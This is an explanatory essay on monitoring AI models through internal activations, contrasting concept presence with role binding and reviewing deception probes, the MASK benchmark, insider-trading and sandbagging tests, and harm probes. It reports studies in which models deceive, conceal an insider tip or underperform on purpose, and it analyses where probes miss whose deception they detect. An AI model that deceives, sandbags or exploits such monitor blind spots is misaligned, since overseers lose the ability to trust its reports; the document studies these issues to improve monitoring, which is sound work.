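# Feature presence and feature binding in monitoring AI systems from their internal activations

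## What it means to detect a concept, and what it means to bind it

The sentence "the model plans to deceive the user" describes a different situation from "the user plans to deceive the model", although the two share all their words and concepts. A developer who watches an AI model for deception needs to know which one is true. Researchers have built tools that detect concepts such as deception, harm or a goal from the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Monitoring applies these tools to a model's activity as it runs, while auditing applies them before or between uses to look for hidden behaviour or aims.

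A tool of this kind can detect deception in both sentences without showing who deceives whom. Presence means that a concept is active somewhere in the numbers being examined, regardless of who it applies to. Binding is the link in the model's representation between a concept and the entity or role it applies to. That entity is the concept's bearer. A readout that reports a concept without its bearer gives an unbound reading.

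### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token position. This vector is called an activation. In the seven open models examined in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), the vectors are between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers long. A layer reads the vector at a position and adds its output to it, so each position carries a running total, called the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, which moves information between positions. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) describes the attention heads of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as copying concepts from other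 tokens into the current one and repackaging them on the way.

A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers associate with a concept. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations, and a linear probe does this by comparing a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of features without labels and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Researchers then name a feature based on the texts on which it is active. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, they add it to the activations and see how the output changes (steering), or remove a direction or component and see what the model can no longer do (ablation).

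Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC or false-positive rate. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags.

Most of these tools assume the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) writes it as x = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where the activation x is a sum of feature vectors vᵢ, each multiplied by a weight aᵢ that gives the feature's strength or simply its presence. A feature readout is just the dot product of x and vᵢ, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is roughly aᵢ if the feature vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and only a few are active at a time.

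### Why a sum of concepts cannot separate the two sentences

In the simplest case, every weight is one. Let *m*, *u* and *d* be the vectors for model, user and deceive. "Plans" occurs in both sentences, so leaving it out doesn't affect the comparison. The first sentence gets the vector *m* + *u* + *d* and the second gets *u* + *m* + *d*. These are the same vector, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

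Any readout *f*, whether a linear probe or a deep network, gives the same output *f*(*h*) for both sentences because the vector *h* is identical for both. Suppose the test consists of balanced role-swapped pairs. The two texts in each pair differ only in who does what to whom, and one is labeled "the model deceives" and the other "the user deceives". Since the readout gives both texts the same output, it is right on one and wrong on the other. Its accuracy is exactly 50%, however complex it is and however many examples it was trained on. Randomizing the output doesn't help, because a readout that outputs "the model" with probability *q* gets on average *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 of the two texts right. AUROC is also 0.5, with ties counted as half, because positive and negative cases have the same scores.

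The same readout may perfectly separate texts that contain deception from texts that do not, so a high score on that easier comparison is no evidence about binding.

Real activations are weighted sums, and the weights could distinguish the two sentences, but only ambiguously. If a network gave the agent (the one who acts) double weight, the sentences would become 2*m* + *u* + *d* and *m* + 2*u* + *d*. These differ by *m* − *u*, so a probe could tell them apart. But a large *m* component could mean either that the model is the one deceiving or merely that the text focuses on the model, and a probe could not tell which from the vector.

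Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate the loss with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. If a network simply adds the feature vectors for the two animals, both scenes get the same representation. They call what is missing relational composition, which is how, or whether, networks combine feature vectors to represent relationships.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, define the binding problem as the inability of existing networks to "dynamically and flexibly bind information that is distributed throughout the network". For example, if a network has separate features for colour and shape, a red apple and a green pear activate the features for red, green, apple and pear, exactly as a green apple and a red pear would. This is called the superposition catastrophe, and Greff and colleagues trace a simple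 form of it to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, used the same idea to build a test from pairs of images that contain identical features but combine them into different objects. They did this because a linear probe's success on individual features gave no information about how the features were combined.

### Role vectors

Paul Smolensky's remedy, from *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), is to multiply each element of a structure (the filler) by a vector for its position (the role) before adding them together. This multiplication is the tensor product, ⊗, which multiplies every entry of the role vector by every entry of the filler vector to produce a table of numbers. The sum of these tables encodes the whole structure.

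Write *a* for the agent role and *p* for the patient role, the one who gets deceived. Leaving out the verb, which contributes the same term to both, the sentences become:

- the model deceives the user: *a* ⊗ *m* + *p* ⊗ *u*
- the user deceives the model: *a* ⊗ *u* + *p* ⊗ *m*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *a* ⊗ (*m* − *u*) − *p* ⊗ (*m* − *u*), which equals (*a* − *p*) ⊗ (*m* − *u*). This is zero only if the two roles have the same vector or the two entities do.

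For example, let *m* = (2, 1), *u* = (0, 3), *a* = (1, 0) and *p* = (0, 1). With these role vectors, the table has one row for the agent and one for the patient.

| Sentence | Plain sum *m* + *u* | Agent row | Patient row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deceives the user | (2, 4) | (2, 1) | (0, 3) |
| The user deceives the model | (2, 4) | (0, 3) | (2, 1) |

Concatenating the rows gives (2, 1, 0, 3) for the first sentence and (0, 3, 2, 1) for the second. A linear probe whose weights are the difference between these vectors, (2, −2, −2, 2), scores the first sentence 4 − 2 + 0 + 6 = 8 and the second 0 − 6 − 4 + 2 = −8. A threshold at zero separates them, so a linear probe is enough for one known pair of entities.

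The probe may fail on another pair. If an auditor has the vector (3, 1) and a client has (2, 0), "The auditor deceives the client" has the encoding (3, 1, 2, 0) and scores 6 − 2 − 4 + 0 = 0. The reverse sentence has the encoding (2, 0, 3, 1) and scores 4 + 0 − 6 + 2 = 0. The probe is back at chance because its weights measure how far the agent differs from the patient along the line from user to model, and the auditor and client do not differ along that line.

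No better choice of fixed weights would cure this, because the question has a blank in it. "Is *x* the deceiver?" has the answer yes for the user and no for the model on one and the same activation, and a function of the activation alone cannot return both. A probe for arbitrary entities therefore has to take the entity as a second input. (If the possible names form a closed list, the probe can instead choose among them.)

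Smolensky's scheme provides the operation such a probe needs, called unbinding. It uses a vector *w* whose dot product with *a* is 1 and with *p* is 0. Summing the rows of the table, weighted by the entries of *w*, gives the agent's vector, which the probe compares with the entity in question. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that this extraction is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, even though the roles are generally not stored in separate parts of the representation.

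If the roles are instead *a* = (1, 1) and *p* = (1, −1), the first sentence has the rows (2, 4) and (2, −2), and the second has (2, 4) and (−2, 2). Adding half of each row still gives the agent, which is (2, 1) in the first sentence and (0, 3) in the second. But neither row is "the agent's row" any more, and the upper row is the plain sum of the two entities. A tool that read only the upper row would find both entities present but could not tell which one is the agent, even though the lower row still holds that information.

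A table of this kind is larger than a model's activation vector, so McCoy and colleagues use a linear map to shrink it to that size. When the roles are fixed, the result has the same form as a scheme in Wattenberg and Viégas's survey, *r* = *Ax* + *By*, where the matrix *A* transforms *x*, whatever fills the first position, and *B* transforms *y*, whatever fills the second.

### What language models do

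Smolensky proposed the scheme as a design. The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary networks develop something like it on their own.

McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor-product equations to the activations of trained networks, then replaced the real activations with the equations' outputs. In one experiment, they gave seven language models sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", using 80 occupations that could each appear as subject or object, and took the activation at the full stop. A decoder given only this vector reconstructed every sentence correctly at all the layers they tried. It did equally well on vectors from an equation with roles for subject, verb and object. A single activation can therefore hold enough information to tell whether the spy is helping or being helped.

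A newly trained decoder shows that the information is available, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the group edited the model's activations. When they changed "clever" from a subject adjective to an object adjective in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

In their smaller experiments, an encoding without positions poorly reproduced the activations of networks that learned to copy or reverse lists of letters, but it worked well for networks that learned to sort the letters alphabetically, where input order is irrelevant. Networks seem able to drop bindings that their task doesn't require, so a given activation may not contain the binding a monitor needs.

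In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) derived probes for subject, verb and object directly from a fitted tensor-product equation, without training a classifier. These probes largely matched the accuracy of ordinary trained probes. In their account, subject and object probes use the same word vectors but unbind different roles. The probes' outputs were limited to a closed list of 77 occupations, and all the sentences shared one template.

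Fixed templates also hide the difference between a sentence's grammatical subject and its agent, which matters for deception. In an active sentence the subject is the agent, but in "the user was deceived by the model" it is the victim. When McCoy and colleagues used sentences with varied structure, including passives, roles based on word order fitted the activations at the full stop much better than roles based on syntax. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested directly for agent and patient in four models. Unlike human similarity judgements, the overall similarity between sentence representations followed syntax and did not reflect whether two sentences had the same agent and patient. They also found little role information in any subset of hidden units, but some attention heads captured agent and patient robustly and independently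 of syntax.

The two results are compatible. A probe can recover word order from an activation even when the answer to "who did it?" contributes little to the activation's overall shape. Greff and colleagues treated binding as a problem with the neural networks of 2020. With the language models of 2026, much of the problem now falls to whoever builds the probe, who has to know where the binding is represented and in what form.

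### Token positions and pooling

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, can also keep concepts apart by representing them at different token positions. In "the model plans to deceive the user," the vector for "model" is near the start and the vector for "user" is at the end. Attention links these positions when a later computation requires it.

A detector that must give one verdict on a whole text has to pool many positions, commonly by averaging over tokens or taking the maximum. Counting only the three content words, the first sentence is the sequence *m*, *d*, *u* and the second is *u*, *d*, *m*. Both have the same average, (*m* + *d* + *u*)/3, and the same feature-by-feature maximum, with model, deceive and user each at full strength. Only position distinguished the sentences, and pooling removes it, so the 50% result applies again.

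Pooling discards links that only position carries, but links that attention has already written into the token vectors can survive. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a toy layer that adds to each token a transformed copy of the token before it, tᵢ + *A*tᵢ₋₁. After such a layer, the word "deceive" carries *d* + *Am* in the first sentence and *d* + *Au* in the second, and the sums over all three words differ by *A*(*m* − *u*). Averaging over a text of a thousand tokens shrinks a difference at a single token to a thousandth of its size but doesn't erase it. A probe with weights for *m*, *u* and *d* alone will still miss it entirely, so the probe also needs weights for the transformed copies.

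A search for meaningful directions may miss some links, even at a single token. Wattenberg and Viégas point to the "ID" vectors that Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2023. Similar ID vectors mark two tokens as belonging together, but the vectors need not have any meaning of their own.

### Echo features and the limits of a catalogue

If networks bind in this additive way, a search for features will find duplicates. A sparse autoencoder trained on vectors of the form *x* + *Ay* is likely to learn two features for each concept, vᵢ for when it comes first in the pair and *A*vᵢ for when it comes second. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features and the general phenomenon feature multiplicity.

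Their example concerns toxic text in the toy layer above. A probe trained on many tokens may learn the direction v + *A*v, while one trained only on the last token of a prompt, a harmless function word, may learn *A*v, the trace of the previous word. Both may predict toxicity well. But subtracting *A*v to make the model less toxic leaves v in place, and v may have more influence on the next word. In that case, the best direction for prediction differs from the best direction for control. They stress that the argument is conjectural, although they cite several reports of such a discrepancy. If it holds for deception, finding that ablating one direction has no effect would not show that the model does not use the concept.

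Multiplicity also bears on the hope that safety work could consist of checking a model's features one by one. Considerable evidence supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store many useful variables as directions. The strong form is that they store everything this way. Monosemanticity is the separate assumption that each direction has one meaning a person can name. If the strong form and monosemanticity were both true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model, and checking each entry could be enough.

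Binding is a reason to doubt that. Representing ten characters in any of four roles takes fourteen vectors and a rule for combining them, whereas a list of the combinations needs forty entries and still doesn't contain the rule. Language models appear to have something like this rule. McCoy and colleagues fitted equations without using any sentence in which "scientist" was the subject, and the equations still handled "scientist" as a subject correctly. Wattenberg and Viégas also expect rare combinations to stay undiscovered as "dark matter", because a dictionary would need enormous amounts of data to find each one.

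Other doubts are unrelated to roles. Some internal variables, such as a counter in a repeated procedure, have meaning only within the computation and no counterpart in the text. A system can also have a disposition without storing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move to another only because a long search came out that way, and it may have no direction that represents the reason. Similarly, a model could mislead people without an active "deception" feature, so an inactive detector does not rule out deception.

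### The ways a reading can be unbound

Who deceives is only one of the things a score for deception can leave out. Each pair below uses the same words twice.

| What the reading leaves open | One text | Another text with the same words |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | The model plans to deceive the user | The user plans to deceive the model |
| Target | The model will deceive the user about the auditor | The model will deceive the auditor about the user |
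| Status | The model did not say that it would deceive the user | The model did say that it would not deceive the user |

In practice, there are usually more than two possible bearers. A deception feature may be active because the assistant intends to mislead, because the user asks for help with a lie, because a news report describes a fraud, or because a character in a story is lying. In fiction, the bearer can be hard to identify even for a reader with the full text, since the assistant may be writing the liar's dialogue.

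The target determines how serious a bound reading is. An assistant that hides a surprise party from a guest on the host's instructions is deceiving someone, but a developer would treat it differently from an assistant that hides its test results from the developer.

Status is whether the text asserts the concept, denies it or only mentions it, as a dictionary entry or a safety policy does. Detecting a feature for negation is not enough to determine status. In the last row of the table, both texts contain "not", but it attaches to a different verb in each, so negation needs binding as much as deception does. Tools that give their results in words have the same limitation. For example, the Jacobian lens lists the words an activation disposes a model to say. If "deceive", "user" and "not" appear on one list, a reader cannot determine the bearer, target or status without other information from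 the readout.

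## Deception probes on chat and role-play: whose deception is detected

Much of the recent work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2025. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model Meta released in December 2024 that is now far behind the leading systems. They wanted to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes honest mistakes.

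### Two training sets, one speaker

The group built two training sets. One contrasts instructions, using a method that Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe and reuse in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. A system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation, tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers then insert a simple factual statement as the model's answer instead of letting the model write one. The statement is the same under both prompts, and the label records only which prompt came before it. The researchers also drop the last five tokens of the answer, so the probe gets the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that would make the sentence true or false.

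The other set uses role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes it as a set of simple scenarios, each of which gives a character something definite to gain from being honest with somebody or from misleading them. The labels record whether the model's reply was honest or deceptive.

Both probes are logistic regressions, linear probes that convert their weighted sum into a probability. They take the residual stream at each token of the response and average over the tokens to get one score. Averaging the tokens' weighted sums gives the same number as taking the weighted sum of their average activation, so this is a form of pooling and loses any binding that only token position carries.

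The tests were closer to the situations that worry developers. In one, the model acts as a trading agent, uses an insider tip against company policy and then answers its manager's question about it. In another, it deliberately underperforms on an evaluation of its capabilities (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called this promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

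The 1% comes from an easy comparison with ordinary chat about topics like recipes or spreadsheets, which involves no deception. The false alarm rate could be higher in conversations where a user describes a fraud, asks for help with a con or wants dialogue for a villain. Natarajan and colleagues note that the 2025 probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, which they attribute to spurious correlations and to errors in combining token scores. Follow-up work they cite found that probes of this kind often flag innocuous fiction and role-play. A 2024 analysis of classifiers trained on similar data concluded that they mainly distinguished factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

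### What the labels determine

In every training example, the assistant gives the answer. In examples labeled "deceptive", the assistant or its character is supposed to be the deceiver, and in examples labeled "honest", nobody deceives anyone. The labels therefore fit "the assistant is deceiving" and "deception is present" equally well.

A small calculation shows how training might favor one over the other. Suppose a text can leave two traces in the averaged activation. One, of strength *g*, appears whenever the text involves deception, whoever commits it. The other, of strength *b*, appears only when the assistant is the deceiver. Suppose also that the deceptive training answers have *g* = 2 and *b* = 1, and that the honest ones have neither trace. The table gives the scores from two possible probes.

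| Text | *g* | *b* | Score with weights (2, 1) | Score with weights (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant deceives | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The assistant truthfully reports a user's deception | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With a threshold of 2.5, both probes classify every training example correctly. But logistic regression usually penalizes the sum of the squared weights, as Natarajan and colleagues' version does. That sum is 5 for the weights (2, 1) and 25 for (0, 5), and (2, 1) has the smallest sum of any weights that score the deceptive answers at 5. Training therefore produces a probe that flags the truthful report.

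If the strengths were reversed, with *g* = 1 and *b* = 2, the same procedure and labels would give the weights (1, 2) and score the truthful report at 1, safely below the threshold. Whether the probe responds to other people's deception therefore depends on how strongly the model represents each trace, and training accuracy doesn't reveal that. Only examples with an honest assistant and a deceiver elsewhere in the text could distinguish the two cases.

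Choosing which tokens a probe reads gives some information about whose deception it detects. A probe restricted to the assistant's response reads only tokens the assistant wrote, and never reads the user's message directly. But the deception in those tokens may be someone else's, as when the assistant summarizes a court case or drafts a scammer's email. Attention can also carry concepts from the user's message into the response's activations.

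One of the contrasting prompts contains the word "deceptive" and the other contains "honest", but the answers that follow are identical. A probe could therefore separate the training examples in an even simpler way, by detecting whatever attention copies from that one word. The model did not write the answers, so it need not have decided to deceive anyone.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* raises the related worry that some developers present their classifiers as deception probes when the training labels effectively mark lies. The paper also describes a 2024 probe trained on only one pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "yes" and with "no". The "you" in the question refers to the assistant, but the probe could learn the difference between the two answers without using that fact.

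### Sixteen ways to deceive

Natarajan and colleagues, of LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, tested which choices in building a probe most affect its performance. They trained 2,000 probes, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying the pair of system prompts, the facts in the answers, the layer and the choice of tokens. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. When they repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

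They conclude that these probes capture the intent to deceive, since the subject the model is talking about, such as whales or historical dates, hardly matters. The evidence does not fully support this, because the choice of prompt would also matter most if a probe responded to the concept named in the prompt, regardless of who it applied to. They also wrote seven control prompts for behaviours such as joking, clarifying and role-play, and the resulting probes formed a separate cluster. This makes it unlikely that the deception probes simply respond to any unusual instruction, but a probe for only the topic of deception would pass the same check.

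The main proposal is to match the probe to the kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues took 16 kinds from a taxonomy published in 1991, including white lies, evasion, forgery and partial truth, and had a language model write an honest and a dishonest prompt for each. They tested the probes on ten sets of conversations. Several came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie and compares their statements with those they make in a neutral setting. The results below are AUROC for five of the ten sets.

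| Test set | Default prompts | Best of the 16 types |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |

Across all ten sets, the mean rose from 0.689 with the default prompts to 0.721 with the best single probe and 0.797 with the best type for each set. The last figure is inflated because the researchers chose the best type for each set after seeing the results, so they also built artificial test sets in which they knew the type beforehand. Matching the probe to the type helped there, but less reliably than the gain to 0.797 would suggest. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with 3 expected by chance.

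The sandbagging result is also a reason for caution about the 2025 figures. A recipe that scored above 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B performed close to chance on the smaller model, using responses that model had generated. The activations probably did contain the information, because on nine of the ten sets, probes trained on part of the set scored at least 0.993 on the rest. However, those probes may have been using cues specific to each set.

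None of the 16 deception types distinguishes who is being deceptive. Every prompt instructs the model about its own answers, for example to embellish the facts, make up sources, deflect, or claim expertise it doesn't have. The types differ in method and occasionally in how the answer relates to the audience, as in the "backstab" prompt, which tells the model to adjust its claims to what the listener wants to hear. No pair contrasts a deceitful assistant with an honest assistant whose user is deceitful. A matched probe reached 0.999 on evasion, but that score doesn't show how the probe would respond to a story about an evasive politician.

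The disinformation set shows that this distinction matters for the labels as well as the probes. A person who asks a model for disinformation knows the result is false. The text may deceive its eventual readers, but the assistant is not deceiving the person it is talking to. Labeling the response dishonest treats a model that helps a user deceive others the same as a model that deceives its user. A developer might well want an alarm in both cases, but would need to act against the user in the first and investigate the model in the second.

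The AUROC of 0.374 on known facts is stranger, because it is worse than chance. In about 63% of comparisons, the default probe gave the truthful answer the higher deception score. A probe that only detected that the scenario involved deception would score truthful and lying answers alike, so its AUROC would be about 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues examined a case where the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions permit omitting damaging information. The default probe flagged the truthful answer to a question about the 737 MAX as deceptive, but a probe trained on overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the default probe may respond when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. If so, the probe responds to the relation between the answer and the role, which is not the relation a monitor needs to detect.

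### When the assistant plays a liar

In the Boeing case, the deceiver could be the spokesperson or the model that writes the spokesperson's lines. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers often cannot tell whether a "deceptive" label describes the character or the model. The default assistant in most models rarely deceives, so researchers commonly place it in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. But a model that continues such a scene may have no deceptive intent of its own for a detector to find, just as an actor playing a liar does not intend to deceive the audience.

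In one example from MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who has concealed a security incident from the President. When the President asks whether the documents are safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assures him that they are. It also describes the agent's rigid posture and racing adrenaline, as a novelist would. MASK counts the answer as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. The agent deceives the President, but it is doubtful that the model deceives anyone, since the only real reader is the person who wrote or ran the scene.

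Smith and colleagues tested whether models treat MASK prompts as real by asking several models whether they would expect to see each prompt in actual use. The newer and larger Google models rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess who would write a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered that it was an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, but it seldom gave those answers for the real prompts. When told that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always returned to its ordinary identity.

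The group acknowledges that a model may judge a scenario to be fictional when asked without having represented it as fictional while answering. The novelistic stage directions are better evidence on this point because nobody asked for them, but they come from individual responses.

There is a separate difficulty with the MASK labels. Each label concerns one chosen statement, and a response can mislead about something else. In a scenario about a church with a rodent infestation, the model admitted that the staff knew of the problem but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were. MASK marked this as honest because the chosen statement was only that the staff knew. When Smith and colleagues had a language model judge the full transcripts, it agreed poorly with the benchmark's labels on several parts of MASK. A probe's AUROC on such a set partly measures the labels. (MASK was designed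 to compare how often different models lie, where errors of this sort do less damage.)

A model that says something false may not be lying, either because it is role-playing or because it believes what it says. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini kept to that identity even when they told it to stop role-playing, and only extensive interrogation or something like a jailbreak, a prompt designed to override a model's instructions, could undo it. They think the system prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, so that "I am Qwen" was false but sincere. When they instead prompted Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen, asking it to stop was enough.

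That detail matters for the 2025 probes, because their contrasting instructions also begin with "Pretend". If Llama-3.3-70B responds to the word as Gemini does, the positive examples in the first training set, like those in the second, are answers given in the role of a deceptive person. When such a probe later flags a villain's dialogue, it may be doing what it was trained to do, which is to detect a character's deception. The insider-trading test has the same ambiguity, because the model speaks as Alpha, a trading bot with an elaborate persona. High scores on it could mean that the probe generalizes from one set of deceptive characters to another.

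### From a misleading answer to the model's own aim

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) distinguishes several questions that the single word "deceptive" covers. He names four mistakes, each of which treats one kind of evidence as a stronger kind.

| Mistake | What the researcher observes | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice or belief | That it had made the choice, or held the belief, before the question |
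| Selection misattribution | The model produces a false answer | That it ranked the false answer above the true one |
| Utility misattribution | The model prefers a false answer | That the benefit of misleading someone contributed to the preference |
| Emergence misattribution | The model misleads when this brings an advantage | That the aim or strategy originated in the model |

He tested these on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For deferred commitment, he told them to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so the runs could not yet differ in what the model had chosen. The later answers were spread over all ten options. When the context did contain a secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. A benchmark that establishes a model's belief by asking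 in a different conversation has a similar problem, because the question creates a new internal state.

Selection happens after the model has assigned probabilities to possible next tokens. Most applications draw the next token at random in proportion to those probabilities, often after removing the least likely ones. Shkolnikov asked questions about a fully visible log. The sampling rule left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one response in five was false, even though the model could have ranked the true answer higher. Natarajan and colleagues also sampled their test responses at random, so some responses labelled as deceptive could be unlucky draws, though nobody has measured how many.

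The test for utility comes closer to the question of who deceives whom. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors, and watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical would reveal more. Shkolnikov ran an equivalent test with Alpha, the trading bot, by varying whether Amy, the manager who receives Alpha's report, already knew about the insider tip. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

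The target's knowledge therefore made a difference, as it should if the answer serves to mislead her. But the averages combine effects that depended strongly on the question's wording. The effects were 59 and 25 points when the question had a positive form, and 8 points and 1 point when it had a negative form.

It is harder to say whose aim the concealment served. Shkolnikov gave Alpha the objective of maximizing returns and varied whether concealment would keep or lose the profits. A character pursuing that objective should conceal less when concealment costs money. For positively worded questions, adding the objective raised Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment kept the profits, and still raised it by 3 points when concealment lost them. The increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points. In another experiment, he told the models that Alpha was fictional and that their own performance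 would receive a separate score. The score had more influence, but Alpha's profits still seemed to have some. Both comparisons are exploratory, and the models did not reliably register the payoffs he varied.

Still, they suggest that an objective may have no single bearer for a probe to identify from activations. A probe for who has the objective assumes a single bearer, such as Alpha or the model. That assumption may fail if behaviour follows a mixture of what the character wants and what the model's instructions reward.

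To test where the strategy came from, Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave Alpha a reason to conceal with prompts that also supplied the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Supplying the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the models evidently did not derive the whole strategy from the motive. He does not claim that they never could, and he leaves open how much of any unprompted strategy comes from training data. He measured answer probabilities, so his results show what a label would have to establish but not whether a probe could detect it.

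The origin of a deceptive tactic does not always matter for monitoring, since Amy is misled to the same extent whether the tactic came from the prompt, the training data or the model's own planning. But the developer's remedy depends on the origin, and showing that a probe has found a scheming model requires evidence of the origin as well as the effect.

### Whether a feature could settle the question

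These difficulties have led some researchers to a more general argument. Deception is an intentional state, so attributing it to an agent means explaining the agent's behaviour by what it believes and wants. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. An observer who knows an animal's goal and sees its action can often infer its belief. With a language model, both the goal and the belief are uncertain. In a pure conversation, the model's only actions are utterances, and when two of them contradict each other, it is unclear which should count as sincere.

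On this view, a feature's activity alone cannot establish whether a model is deceiving. Suppose a direction is active in every known case of deception. Researchers would call it a deception feature because of how the model behaved in those cases. Whether the model is deceiving in a new case would still depend on whether it would have answered differently if its listener had known the truth, and the feature would only be evidence about that, though possibly excellent evidence.

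Deception may also have no common feature for a probe to find, just as the chess program's preference for a move has no direction of its own. Smith and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, unlike any real language model, in which a lookup table stores a model's response to every prompt. Some of its answers would count as deceptive by outward criteria, but no one could tell which ones from their storage addresses.

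A detector can be useful long before anyone has a theory connecting features to intentions. Researchers have found a direction in models' activations that reliably makes them refuse requests, although refusal also seems to require a decision. Some forms of deception may have a similar direction. A supervised probe only has to correlate dependably with deception in the situations where people use it, and a false alarm does little harm if it only leads somebody to read the conversation.

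This seems right but incomplete, and Smith and colleagues largely agree with it. They argue that nobody can yet test whether probes trained on simple examples detect strategic deception, because there are too few cases in which the label is beyond dispute. They do not predict that the probes will fail. The lack of a test hardly matters when a probe's alarm only prompts someone to take a look, but it matters a great deal when the alarm is the main reason to halt a deployment, especially if the model's visible behaviour gives no sign of trouble.

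A more modest goal is to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. The bearer is then the speaker, and such statements are easier to produce in quantity. But role-play is still a problem, because a model that knows it is writing fiction might count as asserting falsehoods even when its character tells the truth. This approach also misses some deception, since the evasion, tricks and partial truths in Natarajan and colleagues' taxonomy can all mislead a listener without a false sentence.

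Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector must be providing useful information. They warn that a detector could pass this test without detecting lies. In Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly hostile werewolves, those players do most of the lying, so a probe that only recognized werewolves would look like a good lie detector.

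## Probes for harmful requests: harm planned, suffered or described

Google uses activation probes to detect people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic has tested a similar system on live traffic to its Claude models. These probes monitor for misuse by users rather than misbehavior by the model, and the concept they detect is harm. Binding matters here too, because people mention harm when they fear it, study it or write fiction about it, as well as when they plan it.

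### Four requests about one poisoning

The requests below share most of their words.

| User | Request | Who would poison whom |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Which poison could I put in my husband's tea without him tasting it? | The user would poison the husband |
| Potential victim | Which poison could my husband put in my tea without me tasting it? | The husband would poison the user |
| Toxicologist | Which poison could this man have put in his wife's tea without her tasting it? | A stranger may have poisoned his wife |
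| Novelist | Which poison could the husband in my novel put in his wife's tea without her tasting it? | One character would poison another |

A probe that detects talk of poisoning should respond to all four requests, and it would be correct, since the concept is present in each. The planner and the potential victim ask about the same act, with only the roles exchanged. The toxicologist has no part in the poisoning, which may already have happened, and the novelist's poisoning is fictional, so nobody gets hurt.

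Other harmless requests differ from harmful ones in the harm concept itself. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a program, and "Which houseplants are poisonous to cats?" is about preventing an accident. A probe could learn to classify both as harmless without representing who would do what to whom.

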